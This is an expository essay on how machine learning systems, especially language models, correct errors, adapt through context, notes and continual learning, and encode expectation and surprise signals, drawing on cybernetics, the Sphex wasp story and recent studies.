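# Error Correction, Preferences and Self-Monitoring in Machine Learning Systems

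## What separates a fixed machine from one that learns

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Programmers write a procedure for adjusting a large set of numbers, run it over many examples, and keep the numbers that result. The most widely used systems of this kind are language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Companies usually train them further to act as assistants. People who use them describe them in psychological terms, saying that a model noticed its mistake, was surprised by a result, isn't sure, or prefers one task to another. Some of these descriptions may be accurate, but others would apply equally well to a household appliance, and it is harder than it seems to tell which are which. Naturalists argued about the same problem in wasps in the nineteenth century, and engineers met it again with torpedoes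 in the 1940s.

### A thermostat with a bad sensor

A thermostat set to 20 °C with a sensor that reads 2 degrees low will heat the room to 22 °C, because the heater stops only when the sensor reads 20. If an open window cools the room, the thermostat will reliably bring it back to 22 °C. It will keep making this error because it can't change its own rule, and it can't detect the error because its only temperature reading comes from the faulty sensor.

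The controller now gets an accurate thermometer, which it checks once a day. It also stores a number, *b*, which starts at 0, and adds it to every sensor reading. The room settles at 22 − *b* degrees, where the adjusted reading equals 20. Each day the controller subtracts 20 from the thermometer's reading and raises *b* by half the difference. On the first day the room is 2 degrees too warm, so *b* becomes 1. The next day it is 1 degree too warm, so *b* becomes 1.5. The error halves with each correction, so after *n* corrections it is 2/2ⁿ degrees.

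In a small way, this controller learns. If someone removes the accurate thermometer after a month, the room stays very nearly at 20, because the controller still has *b*. But if that thermometer read 1 degree low, the room would settle at 21 and stay there, because the controller would measure an error of zero. The rule of removing half the difference is also as fixed as anything in the thermostat. If the designer had set the controller to remove two and a half times the difference, the errors would run 2, −3, 4.5, −6.75, and the controller could not detect that its corrections were making things worse. A learning system is therefore still a fixed machine at some level, but it has more below that level that can change.

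It therefore helps to ask what a system compares with what, what changes as a result, and how long the change lasts, rather than only whether it corrects its errors. The thermostat compares a sensor reading with a set point and switches its heater, which stays in that state until the next reading. The controller compares an independent reading with the same set point and changes *b*, and the new value lasts until something overwrites it.

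Three things can change in a language model: its output, its context and its weights. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including its own earlier output. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. The controller's *b* is in effect its only weight.

### Purpose as feedback

The habit of describing machines by their errors and goals owes much to a short wartime essay. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to extrapolate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they generalized from this work in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed that an object's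 behavior is teleological, meaning purposeful and controlled by feedback, when the object's distance from some final state guides what it does.

A clock fails this test because its orderly movement heads for no particular final condition. A gun fails too, because people use it for purposes but reaching a goal is no part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, and by the same standard so does a thermostat. The essay also describes overcorrection. A machine chasing a moving light may turn too hard, overshoot, turn back even harder, and swing wider until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth.

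The scheme leaves out learning. Rosenblueth and colleagues sort behaviour by whether it is active, purposeful, steered by feedback and predictive, all of which concern what an object does during a single pursuit. A torpedo that steered better on its hundredth run than on its first would be classed with one that never improved. They mention learning only once, to say that a robot built with the means of the day would have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. (Alan Turing proposed educating a machine seven years later.) They also chose to study only inputs and outputs, not internal structure. Their method can therefore be used to examine whether a machine hits its target, but not whether it carries any internal record of how likely it was to miss.

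### Four capacities, each with a weak and a strong reading

Much disagreement about machines that "correct themselves" or "want things" comes from people using the same word in a weaker and a stronger sense. Four capacities need this distinction.

In the weak sense, error correction means changing an output to shrink the gap between a measured value and a reference, as a thermostat does. In the strong sense, it means that a system finds a fault in its own answer or rule and repairs it. A student does this when she rereads a proof, finds the line that doesn't follow and fixes it. The controller with the extra thermometer does it only partly, because it repairs its rule only in the one place where its designer expected trouble, and it uses a reference that someone else supplied.

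The 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues supplies a good weak reading of expectation-tracking, in which a device computes a value for something that hasn't happened yet and acts on it. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. The essay also counts orders of prediction. The cat predicts one path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. Even higher-order prediction doesn't satisfy the strong reading, which requires the system to keep its prediction, compare it with what then arrives, and behave differently because of the difference, called the prediction error. A cat that stops when the mouse fails to come out from behind the sofa would meet this requirement. A language model meets the weak reading by construction, because it computes probabilities for the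 next piece of text at every step, but that doesn't show that it meets the strong one.

A laptop that displays its battery level monitors itself in a weak sense, because one part measures another. Strong self-monitoring needs a second-order representation, meaning an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system, such as "my answer was a guess". The representation has to vary with the state it represents, and the system has to use it in some way, for instance by checking the guess before acting on it. A language model's words are poor evidence of such a representation, because the model may produce "I'm not sure" either because it has one or because people in its training text tended to write that after hard questions.

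Of the capacities discussed here, preference is the easiest to attribute to a machine in a weak sense. A thermostat brings a room to about 20 degrees and counteracts whatever pushes the temperature elsewhere, and its set point is more stable than any human taste. In the strong sense, preference requires a ranking over many outcomes. The ranking should survive a rewording of the options, and it should be consistent, so that a system which picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. It should also govern what the system does when a choice means giving something up. The thermostat has a target but no ranking, so it cannot trade a degree of warmth for a smaller gas bill.

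Most real systems will fall between the two readings, and a system can score high on one capacity without scoring high on the others. For example, a smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is low monitors itself but doesn't correct any errors.

### The wasp at the burrow

It can be hard to establish even that a behaviour is fixed, as the standard example shows. The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes in alone to look round, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to look again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story across three decades, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the adjective "sphexish" from it for behaviour that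 looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to its original sources, which describe much more varied behaviour. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. A few lines later, he described another colony of the same species, where the first wasp he tested dragged the cricket straight in after only two or three rounds, and her neighbours learned to do the same, some sooner than others. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on one wasp of a different *Sphex* species, and she broke out of the loop after four rounds, then after four on another day, then after seven. A popular biology book of 1931 gave Fabre's forty and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book, included only Fabre's forty repetitions.

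The most systematic test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the loop is real, but not every wasp stays in it. Repeating the visit may also make sense. Brockmann thought the routine almost certainly protects against prey getting stuck in the burrow, and an earlier study by Walter Teschner showed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so they would have to learn a new movement to skip it.

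It is just as easy to credit an animal with too much flexibility. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to a related digger wasp that feeds its larvae over many days. Before inspecting the nest, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. After the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Oi and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on what the wasp finds inside. That may well be right, but a wasp with the rigid routine "refuse, look, accept" would produce the same numbers whatever the nest contained. Telling the two apart requires changing the nest's contents, which the ethologist Gerard Baerends had done by 1941. Keijzer recounts that Baerends used artificial plaster nests to alter the number of caterpillars, and that the wasps adjusted how much food they brought,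 with an effect that lasted through the day and even into the next.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is harder to test than a wasp in one respect. Its answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, because of how people build and run it.

In pretraining, a program cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. The network always receives the true preceding text as input, no matter how badly it predicted that text.

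Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the network on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect judgements of which answers people prefer, train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements, and adjust the language model's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often replace the reward model by testing whether an answer is correct or code runs. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning, and it makes actions that bring more reward more likely. An error in pretraining is a departure from somebody's text, while an error in reinforcement learning is a low score. That score is only as reliable as the reward model or checker that produces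 it, a weakness shared by the controller with the faulty reference thermometer.

Developers then usually freeze the model, so its weights no longer change while people use it. To produce an answer, the software runs the network on the user's text, picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A mistake early in the answer therefore stays in the model's input for the rest of it, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that errors accumulate over many steps of reasoning. The model can also correct the mistake later, because it is still in the input. Since the software commonly picks tokens partly by chance, a model can answer a question incorrectly once and correctly the next time without having learned anything.

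A frozen model can still change its behaviour a good deal. If its input lists English words with their French equivalents and ends with "cheese", it will probably continue with "fromage", even without an instruction to translate. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same. The change disappears when the list is removed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory between calls. A chat program makes the model seem to remember by sending the earlier conversation, or a shortened form of it, with each new message.

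Whether such a system is "fixed" or "adaptive" therefore depends on the stretch of time one has in mind.

| Period | What the system compares | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Its prediction with the actual next token, or its answer with a standard of quality | The weights | Until further training overwrites it |
| One conversation | Nothing by design; new text simply feeds into the next prediction | The context, and through it the output | Until the text drops out of the context |
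| Months of use | Whatever the surrounding software arranges, such as the result of a task with its goal | Stored notes, which return to the context later | Until someone, or the software, deletes the notes |

Intuitions from animals mislead most in the bottom row. A wasp that has inspected her nest stores the result in her own nervous system, whereas a deployed language model's lasting record is generally kept outside the network. van Duijn and colleagues describe software that has a model write down what went wrong in a failed attempt and gives it those notes at the next one, and other software that lets a model read and write an external store. Developers could instead train the weights on new experience as it arrives, but this is still too slow for most applications, and the field of continual learning exists largely because new training tends to damage what a network learned before.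 A model that has been deployed for a year without retraining has the same weights it had on its first day. If a user finds the assistant better in spring than it was in autumn, the company has most likely replaced its weights.

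## How learning systems correct errors in training, and what stops afterwards

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, resembles the controller that removes half of its error each day. In the smallest example, the network has one weight, *w*, and predicts *w* times *x*. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and a training example has input *x* = 2 and target 6. The prediction is 2, so the error (prediction minus target) is −4.

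The procedure next calculates which way to move *w*, and how far. It measures the prediction's error as half the squared error, which is 8 here. The gradient is the rate at which this measure changes as *w* rises, and it equals the error times the input, −4 × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, raising *w* will reduce the measure. The procedure multiplies the gradient by a step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from *w*, which moves from 1 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6. A second step brings it to 4.56, and each further step reduces the error to 60% of its previous size, so *w* approaches 3. With a step size of 0.6, the error would grow at every step, as it would in a controller set to overcorrect.

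A language model has billions of weights instead of one, and the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all of them together. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.30, and a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69.

The model does very little of this correction itself. The people who wrote the training text unknowingly supplied the target. Engineers chose the measure of error and the step size, and a separate program computes the gradient and changes the weights. If a misprint changed the target from 6 to 9, the program would move *w* towards 4.5 just as reliably. The model makes the prediction, and its weights store the result of the correction. In reinforcement learning it contributes somewhat more, because it also produces the attempts that are scored, but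 the score still comes from outside the model. Training is therefore error correction in the weak sense, even if it produces a system that can later find faults in its own work.

When training ends, a model also stops receiving targets from outside, so a deployed assistant is not shown the sentence it should have written. Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning (learning from the gap between successive predictions), discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*. He objected that a language model learns from "something that will never be available during its normal life".

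### The same mistake tomorrow

If engineers freeze the one-weight model after its first step, it will keep answering 3.6. Telling it that the answer is 6 has no effect, because it has no input for corrections. A language model can read a correction in its context, but in a new conversation it is as likely to make the mistake as before unless something carries the correction over.

Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden explained in October 2026, in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, that most medical devices based on AI are "locked" after approval and don't learn from new data. Locking keeps the device the same as the version the regulator approved, but it may become less accurate if, for example, a hospital buys a different scanner. An update could fix that, but it can also change other characteristics of the device, so someone has to validate the new version before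 doctors use it.

### How a frozen model learns from its context

The only adaptation left inside the model after training is in-context learning, which researchers partly understand. Much of their explanation concerns attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that one type, the induction head, is important. If "Marta Quill" appeared earlier in a text and "Marta" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed the first "Marta" and makes "Quill" more probable. This works even if the name never occurred in training, because the head follows repetition in the text and doesn't depend on particular words.

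Copying can't explain how a model translates "cheese" when the examples translate only other words. Function-vector heads seem to matter more here. They compute a compact representation of the task, such as "English to French", which researchers can extract and add to the model's computation to get the same behaviour without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their output with its average, then gave the models ten worked examples and a new question. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the best function-vector heads were left in place.

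The earlier work reached a different conclusion largely because it instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more for that in most of the models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the simpler induction mechanism may be a step toward the function-vector mechanism.

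A more mathematical account treats the context as equivalent to a change in the weights, although the weights themselves stay fixed. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analysed an attention layer followed by an ordinary network layer. Suppose attention passes on the value 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next weight is 4. With the context, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same result, so the context has the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. Dherin and colleagues prove the general version with matrices. The computer never calculates the altered weight, and the equivalent change differs from one token to the next, so there is no single set of new weights to save.

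Dherin and colleagues point out that one can write any series of weight changes as gradient descent on some measure, so calling this process gradient descent means little by itself. But they also work through a simplified network, with specially chosen weights, whose answers do match those of gradient descent. If its built-in *w* is 1, such a network answers 3 when given 3 and no example. With the example "2 goes with 6" in its context, it answers 5.4, which is 1.8 × 3, exactly the answer the one-weight model would give after its training step. The stored *w* is still 1. This proves that a network can do gradient descent on its context, but not that large language models do. *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists the gradient descent account next to a rival one, in which the model in effect performs Bayesian inference, using the examples as evidence about which task is at hand. The two accounts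 needn't exclude each other.

It also matters whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one it already knows. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) separates retrieval, where the examples come from a task that the model met in training, from "true" in-context learning, where the task is new. Translating "cheese" is almost certainly retrieval, because the model learned the French word in training and the examples only show it which task to do.

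*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn new material from their context. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models could hardly have seen, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual of a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so the material was new. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst on tasks that required working out a law from data or simulating an environment, solving 11.8%. Many failures came from ignoring information in the context. These results date from February 2026, and newer models may well do better, but they show that a model can have information in its context without learning from it.

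The mathematical account also shows why in-context learning ends with the context. The implied weight change comes from the difference the context makes, so it is zero when there is no context.

### Notes and retraining

The easiest way to make a change last is to have an agent (a language model that software lets act in repeated steps) keep notes, such as "the tests fail unless the database is running". Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE do this in a more organized way, extracting lessons from individual tasks and merging them into one shared memory in ordinary language. A temporary in-context change then recurs whenever the model reads the memory file.

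However, rereading notes takes compute every time. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) calculates that if a system only ever adds notes and rereads them all for each task, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of tasks. If each task adds a 100-token lesson, the file holds a manageable 100,000 tokens after a thousand tasks, but the model will have read about 50 million tokens of notes by then. The proposed remedy is to let the store grow and load only a small part of it for each query. The selection is then important, because a lesson has no effect unless it is loaded. Bad lessons also remain in the file along with good ones.

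Developers can instead collect data while a model is in use and train on it later. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Javed says that, as he understands it, the code editor Cursor does this for its autocomplete model by gathering data from many users and then updating the weights once from the whole batch. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning. A programmer who wants to teach the model a specific habit has to compete with perhaps 100,000 others whose data go into the same update.

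Retraining can also update a model's knowledge. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method that uses a second language model to turn new events into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for further training. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. Gemma 3, one of the models, reached 79.07% accuracy with Synapse, compared with 53.73% for a competing method. Searching a database still worked better for exact figures such as a hurricane's wind speed.

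### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it works on a problem. If a model multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and a prompt gives the examples "2 goes with 6" and "3 goes with 9" and asks what goes with 5, software can run gradient descent on the two pairs until *w* is close to 3, answer 15, and then restore the old weight. This is useful for hard problems, but restoring the weight discards what the model learned. Continual learning methods aim to preserve what a model has learned while it keeps learning new things.

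A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights equal to 1. It correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The new answer is right, but the model now answers 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the second did nothing to preserve the first answer. In large networks this is called catastrophic forgetting. Alternating between the two examples would have found the weights that fit both. Replay, or rehearsal, applies this idea by mixing old material into new training. It works, but the amount of old material keeps growing.

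Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model with 1.3 billion weights forgot as it learned new facts. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Their method replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. For each fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the model read often for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. The score then fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

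A small replication by Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, is less encouraging. They rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. The model kept its old abilities to within about a point, but it gained only 2.5 points on the exam. Methods that caused more forgetting also produced larger gains, so some of the protection may come from learning less.

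O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that the metal zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The questions tested whether the model could use each fact as well as recite it, for instance by judging whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. In one condition they trained each fact by repeating the same statement in two formats, and in another they used 24 varied examples. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. The original model got 91% right when the fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient grading.

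Accuracy on the first fact depended much more on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts than on how they had taught the first one. It was 8 or 9% when ten later facts were taught as repeated statements, and between 44 and 48% when they were taught as varied examples. The size of the weight changes may explain this difference, because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than varied examples do, and the researchers did not control for this.

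They also found that forgotten facts aren't always erased. When the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact had typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it gained when the researchers first taught it. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact taught later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones, but the experiment doesn't establish that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

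Rehearsal, which includes some old material in each new update, helps a model retain what it learned earlier. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that after five later updates, a model kept 84.8% of what it had learned on its first task with rehearsal, and 19.3% without it. Across 3,000 facts, however, the sequence of updates with rehearsal reached only 31.0% recall, compared with 61.2% when the same model trained on all the facts at once.

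Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. For example, some units end up outputting zero for every input, which makes their gradient zero too, so gradient descent can never revive them. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton attributes the problem to a loss of randomness, because ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up their variety. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding units with new random weights, and training determines which ones are useful. To counter forgetting, he proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, and they offer no results from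 a large language model in the interview.

### What deployed systems do

In late 2026 most of this is still confined to research. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says of ordinary assistants that "the weights never change" while they talk to people. His hosts, who disagreed with him about a good deal, responded by citing memory features, in-context learning and Cursor's batch updates. No one named a widely used assistant that updates its weights from each conversation. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues likewise describes a growing role for learning at the time of use.

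Claims that models now rewrite themselves call for some caution. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a 27-billion-weight model was given its own weights, a set of graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But most sessions ended without an edit, and the three smaller versions either changed nothing or broke themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Here too, the grades came from outside the model. According to The Rio Times, no one had independently replicated the result.

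### The big world argument

Sutton and Javed think that freezing a trained system is a mistake in principle. In what they call the big world hypothesis, they argue that the world must be vastly more complex than any agent in it, because it contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation. It can't be accurate everywhere, so it should be accurate where the agent is, and the agent needs a different approximation when it moves on or the world changes. No amount of training beforehand removes this need, and neither does simulated data, because a simulation is a much smaller world than the real one.

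Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, suggested storing the skills that everyone needs in the weights and whatever is particular to one user in the context. Javed accepted that context has a place but insisted that the weights must change too. He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Patel had asked Sutton why language models couldn't be the base on which later learning builds. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad but has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into it. Javed, by contrast, accepts any amount of pretraining and objects only to stopping there. But he doubts that his methods would work on an existing model, since they have to learn how to learn from the beginning.

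The argument seems to show that something in the system must keep changing, but not that it has to be the weights. A processor with fixed circuits can still run a program that learns, because the program stores its results in memory. A frozen network with good enough notes might do the same. Whether it can in practice depends on what there is to learn. For a single fact, notes look better than weight changes at present, judging by the experiment of O'Neill and colleagues, where a sentence in the prompt beat every method of writing the fact into the weights. For a whole body of new rules, the low scores that Dou and colleagues found suggest that notes often fail even when they contain everything needed.

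Some things, such as walking by sight and factory sensor data, hardly fit into notes at all. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Models that predict when a machine needs maintenance had to learn each new configuration while the old ones stayed in production. A text file would not have helped, and there was too much data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. The test used company records rather than a system in service, but it is the kind of case that Sutton and Javed have in mind.

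## Whether models form expectations and react when these fail

Sutton objects to freezing a trained model partly because he thinks language models are not surprised by how people reply to them. In September 2025, he told Patel that a language model has no real prediction of what people will say in reply to it. Patel pointed out that a model will answer if asked what a user might say next. Sutton agreed, but he didn't count the answer as a prediction, because models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and would carry on unchanged if the user said something else.

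Patel replied that models do adjust within a context, for example when one writes that its approach to a maths problem is wrong and tries another. He also suggested that next-token prediction is literally a prediction followed by an update. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, something the model should say, rather than the world's response.

They disagreed partly because they used "not surprised" in different senses. It may mean that a model doesn't predict what the world will do, that nothing inside it registers a failed prediction, or that a failed prediction doesn't change it permanently. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a weather station that logs the error of each forecast but never revises its formula makes predictions and registers their failure, but those failures don't change how it makes later forecasts.

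Sutton is right that conversations don't lastingly change ordinary assistants, because their weights stay the same. Whether these assistants make predictions about the world is less clear. His distinction between actions and observations fits the assistant's own words, but a language model can also compute probabilities for other people's words. During pretraining, every token comes from someone else. In a chat, the same network processes the user's message and can assign a probability to each word before reaching it. Chat software doesn't use these probabilities, but researchers can extract them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) did this for five assistant models in conversations where a small model played the user. The assistants were clearly less certain about the user's next word than about their own.

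These models have expectations about what a user will write, but these may be poor. Post-training typically adjusts the weights based only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so it gives the model no practice at predicting users.

### Surprisal and entropy

Information theory measures how unexpected an event is by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the event beforehand. An event with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 0.01 has about 6.6 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has a low surprisal and "Tokyo" a high one. Katz calls a model "surprised" only in this mathematical sense. This caution is sensible because anyone can calculate surprisal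 from the model's probabilities, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

Pretraining reduces the average surprisal of the tokens in the training text. Engineers call this average the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.6 bits, and the average is 3.2. *CIG* (2026) measures how much new information each remark adds to a discussion, and it uses the same average to score remarks. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which give the result in nats instead of bits. One bit is 0.69 nats, which is the error given earlier for a token with a probability of 50%.

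A high surprisal doesn't always mean that a prediction went wrong, so one should compare it with the entropy, which is the average surprisal expected before the event. Rolling a six with a fair die has a surprisal of 2.6 bits, but so does every other result. The entropy is therefore also 2.6 bits, and nobody who expected a fair die should revise that expectation. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the unlikely token, at 3.3 bits, is much more surprising than expected.

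Once a model is in use, nobody normally calculates the loss. If the model still reacts to failed predictions, the network itself must compute something similar from its input text.

### Better or worse than expected

Surprisal makes no distinction between good and bad news. The temporal-difference error, the basis of the learning method that Sutton helped invent, does. Suppose a system estimates the value *V*(*s*) of its current state *s*, meaning the total reward it expects from there on. It acts, receives a reward *r*, and arrives in a new state *s′*. The error is

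δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*),

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Say the system valued its state at 0.5, got no reward, and landed in a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so things have turned out better than expected. The system then raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, *V*(*s*) moves from 0.5 to 0.54. Had the new state been worth nothing, the error would have been −0.5 and the estimate would have dropped to 0.45. No reward has arrived in either case. The system learns from the difference between its own successive estimates, which is why the method works for actions that pay off only much later. Neuroscientists have linked the activity of dopamine neurons in several species to errors of this kind.

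*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result showing something similar inside Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. In a small text game, the model chose left or right, which led to a place called Apple or Orange and earned nothing, and then chose left or right again for a reward. To do well, it had to value its first move by what that move led to. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random moves, it often found the best route. A version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

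An algorithm that learns from temporal-difference errors described the model's choices better than one that counts only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeats earlier moves. Demircan and colleagues searched the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few active features to make each feature easier to interpret. About two fifths of the way through the network, they found a feature that correlated with the fitted algorithm's errors at 0.58, which means the two share about a third of their variation. The feature jumped when a reward changed without warning and when a familiar move led to the wrong place.

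A correlation could be a by-product of something else, so the researchers manipulated the feature directly. When they set it to zero before each choice, the model earned less and its choices resembled the learning algorithm's less. Zeroing a different feature in the same layer, the one least related to the error, had no such effect on the model's choices. This control is fairly weak, since a feature unrelated to the game may hardly be active during it. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value also made later layers track the values of the moves less closely.

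Another of their experiments separates this signal from surprisal. The model read a random walk of 401 steps around a hidden map of fifteen places in three clusters, without rewards, and had to predict the next place. Temporal-difference learning also works here, with the places likely to come up later taking the role of the reward. The best-matching feature correlated at 0.60 with the errors of such a learner, while the best match for the surprisal of the next place reached only 0.18. Switching off the error feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This loss is larger than it looks, because each place has about four neighbours and the walk picks among them at random, so no predictor could score much above 25%.

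It is odd but possible for a network trained to predict text to contain such an algorithm. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a proof by Wang and colleagues that, with suitably chosen weights, each layer of a simple transformer performs one round of temporal-difference learning on the examples in its context. Like the earlier proof about gradient descent, this one shows that a network can run the algorithm, but not that Llama does.

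Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately for each task and asked others to repeat the work on different language models. No direct replication appears to have followed. The closest later study, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), examined Qwen 2.5 models as they solved maths problems. It defined the value of an unfinished solution as the model's chance of reaching the right answer from there, and estimated it by having the model finish the same solution several times. If one paragraph raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.7, its error is +0.5 (with γ = 1). A small network could estimate these errors from less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In the paper's examples, one such neuron's activation peaks when the model finds the decisive step and dips when it makes a logical mistake.

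When the researchers used these readings to pick the best of four candidates for each next paragraph, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. But in this procedure outside software uses the signal, and the study doesn't establish that the models use it themselves. Xu and colleagues did find that disabling a related group of neurons that predict value cut accuracy from 75.2% to about 20%. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of these neurons may simply have unusually large activations, so disabling them could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to reward. They also excluded every paragraph that changed the chance of success by 0.3 or less, so the result applies only to large surprises.

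### How an unlikely token changes the next prediction

Most text that a model reads brings no reward, so a general capacity for surprise would need a signal for any unexpected token. Asvin G. and Lindsey found one in Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped the activations at one layer by the surprisal of the latest token, measured against the model's own previous prediction, and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from expected to unexpected tokens, so the network encodes how unlikely the last token was.

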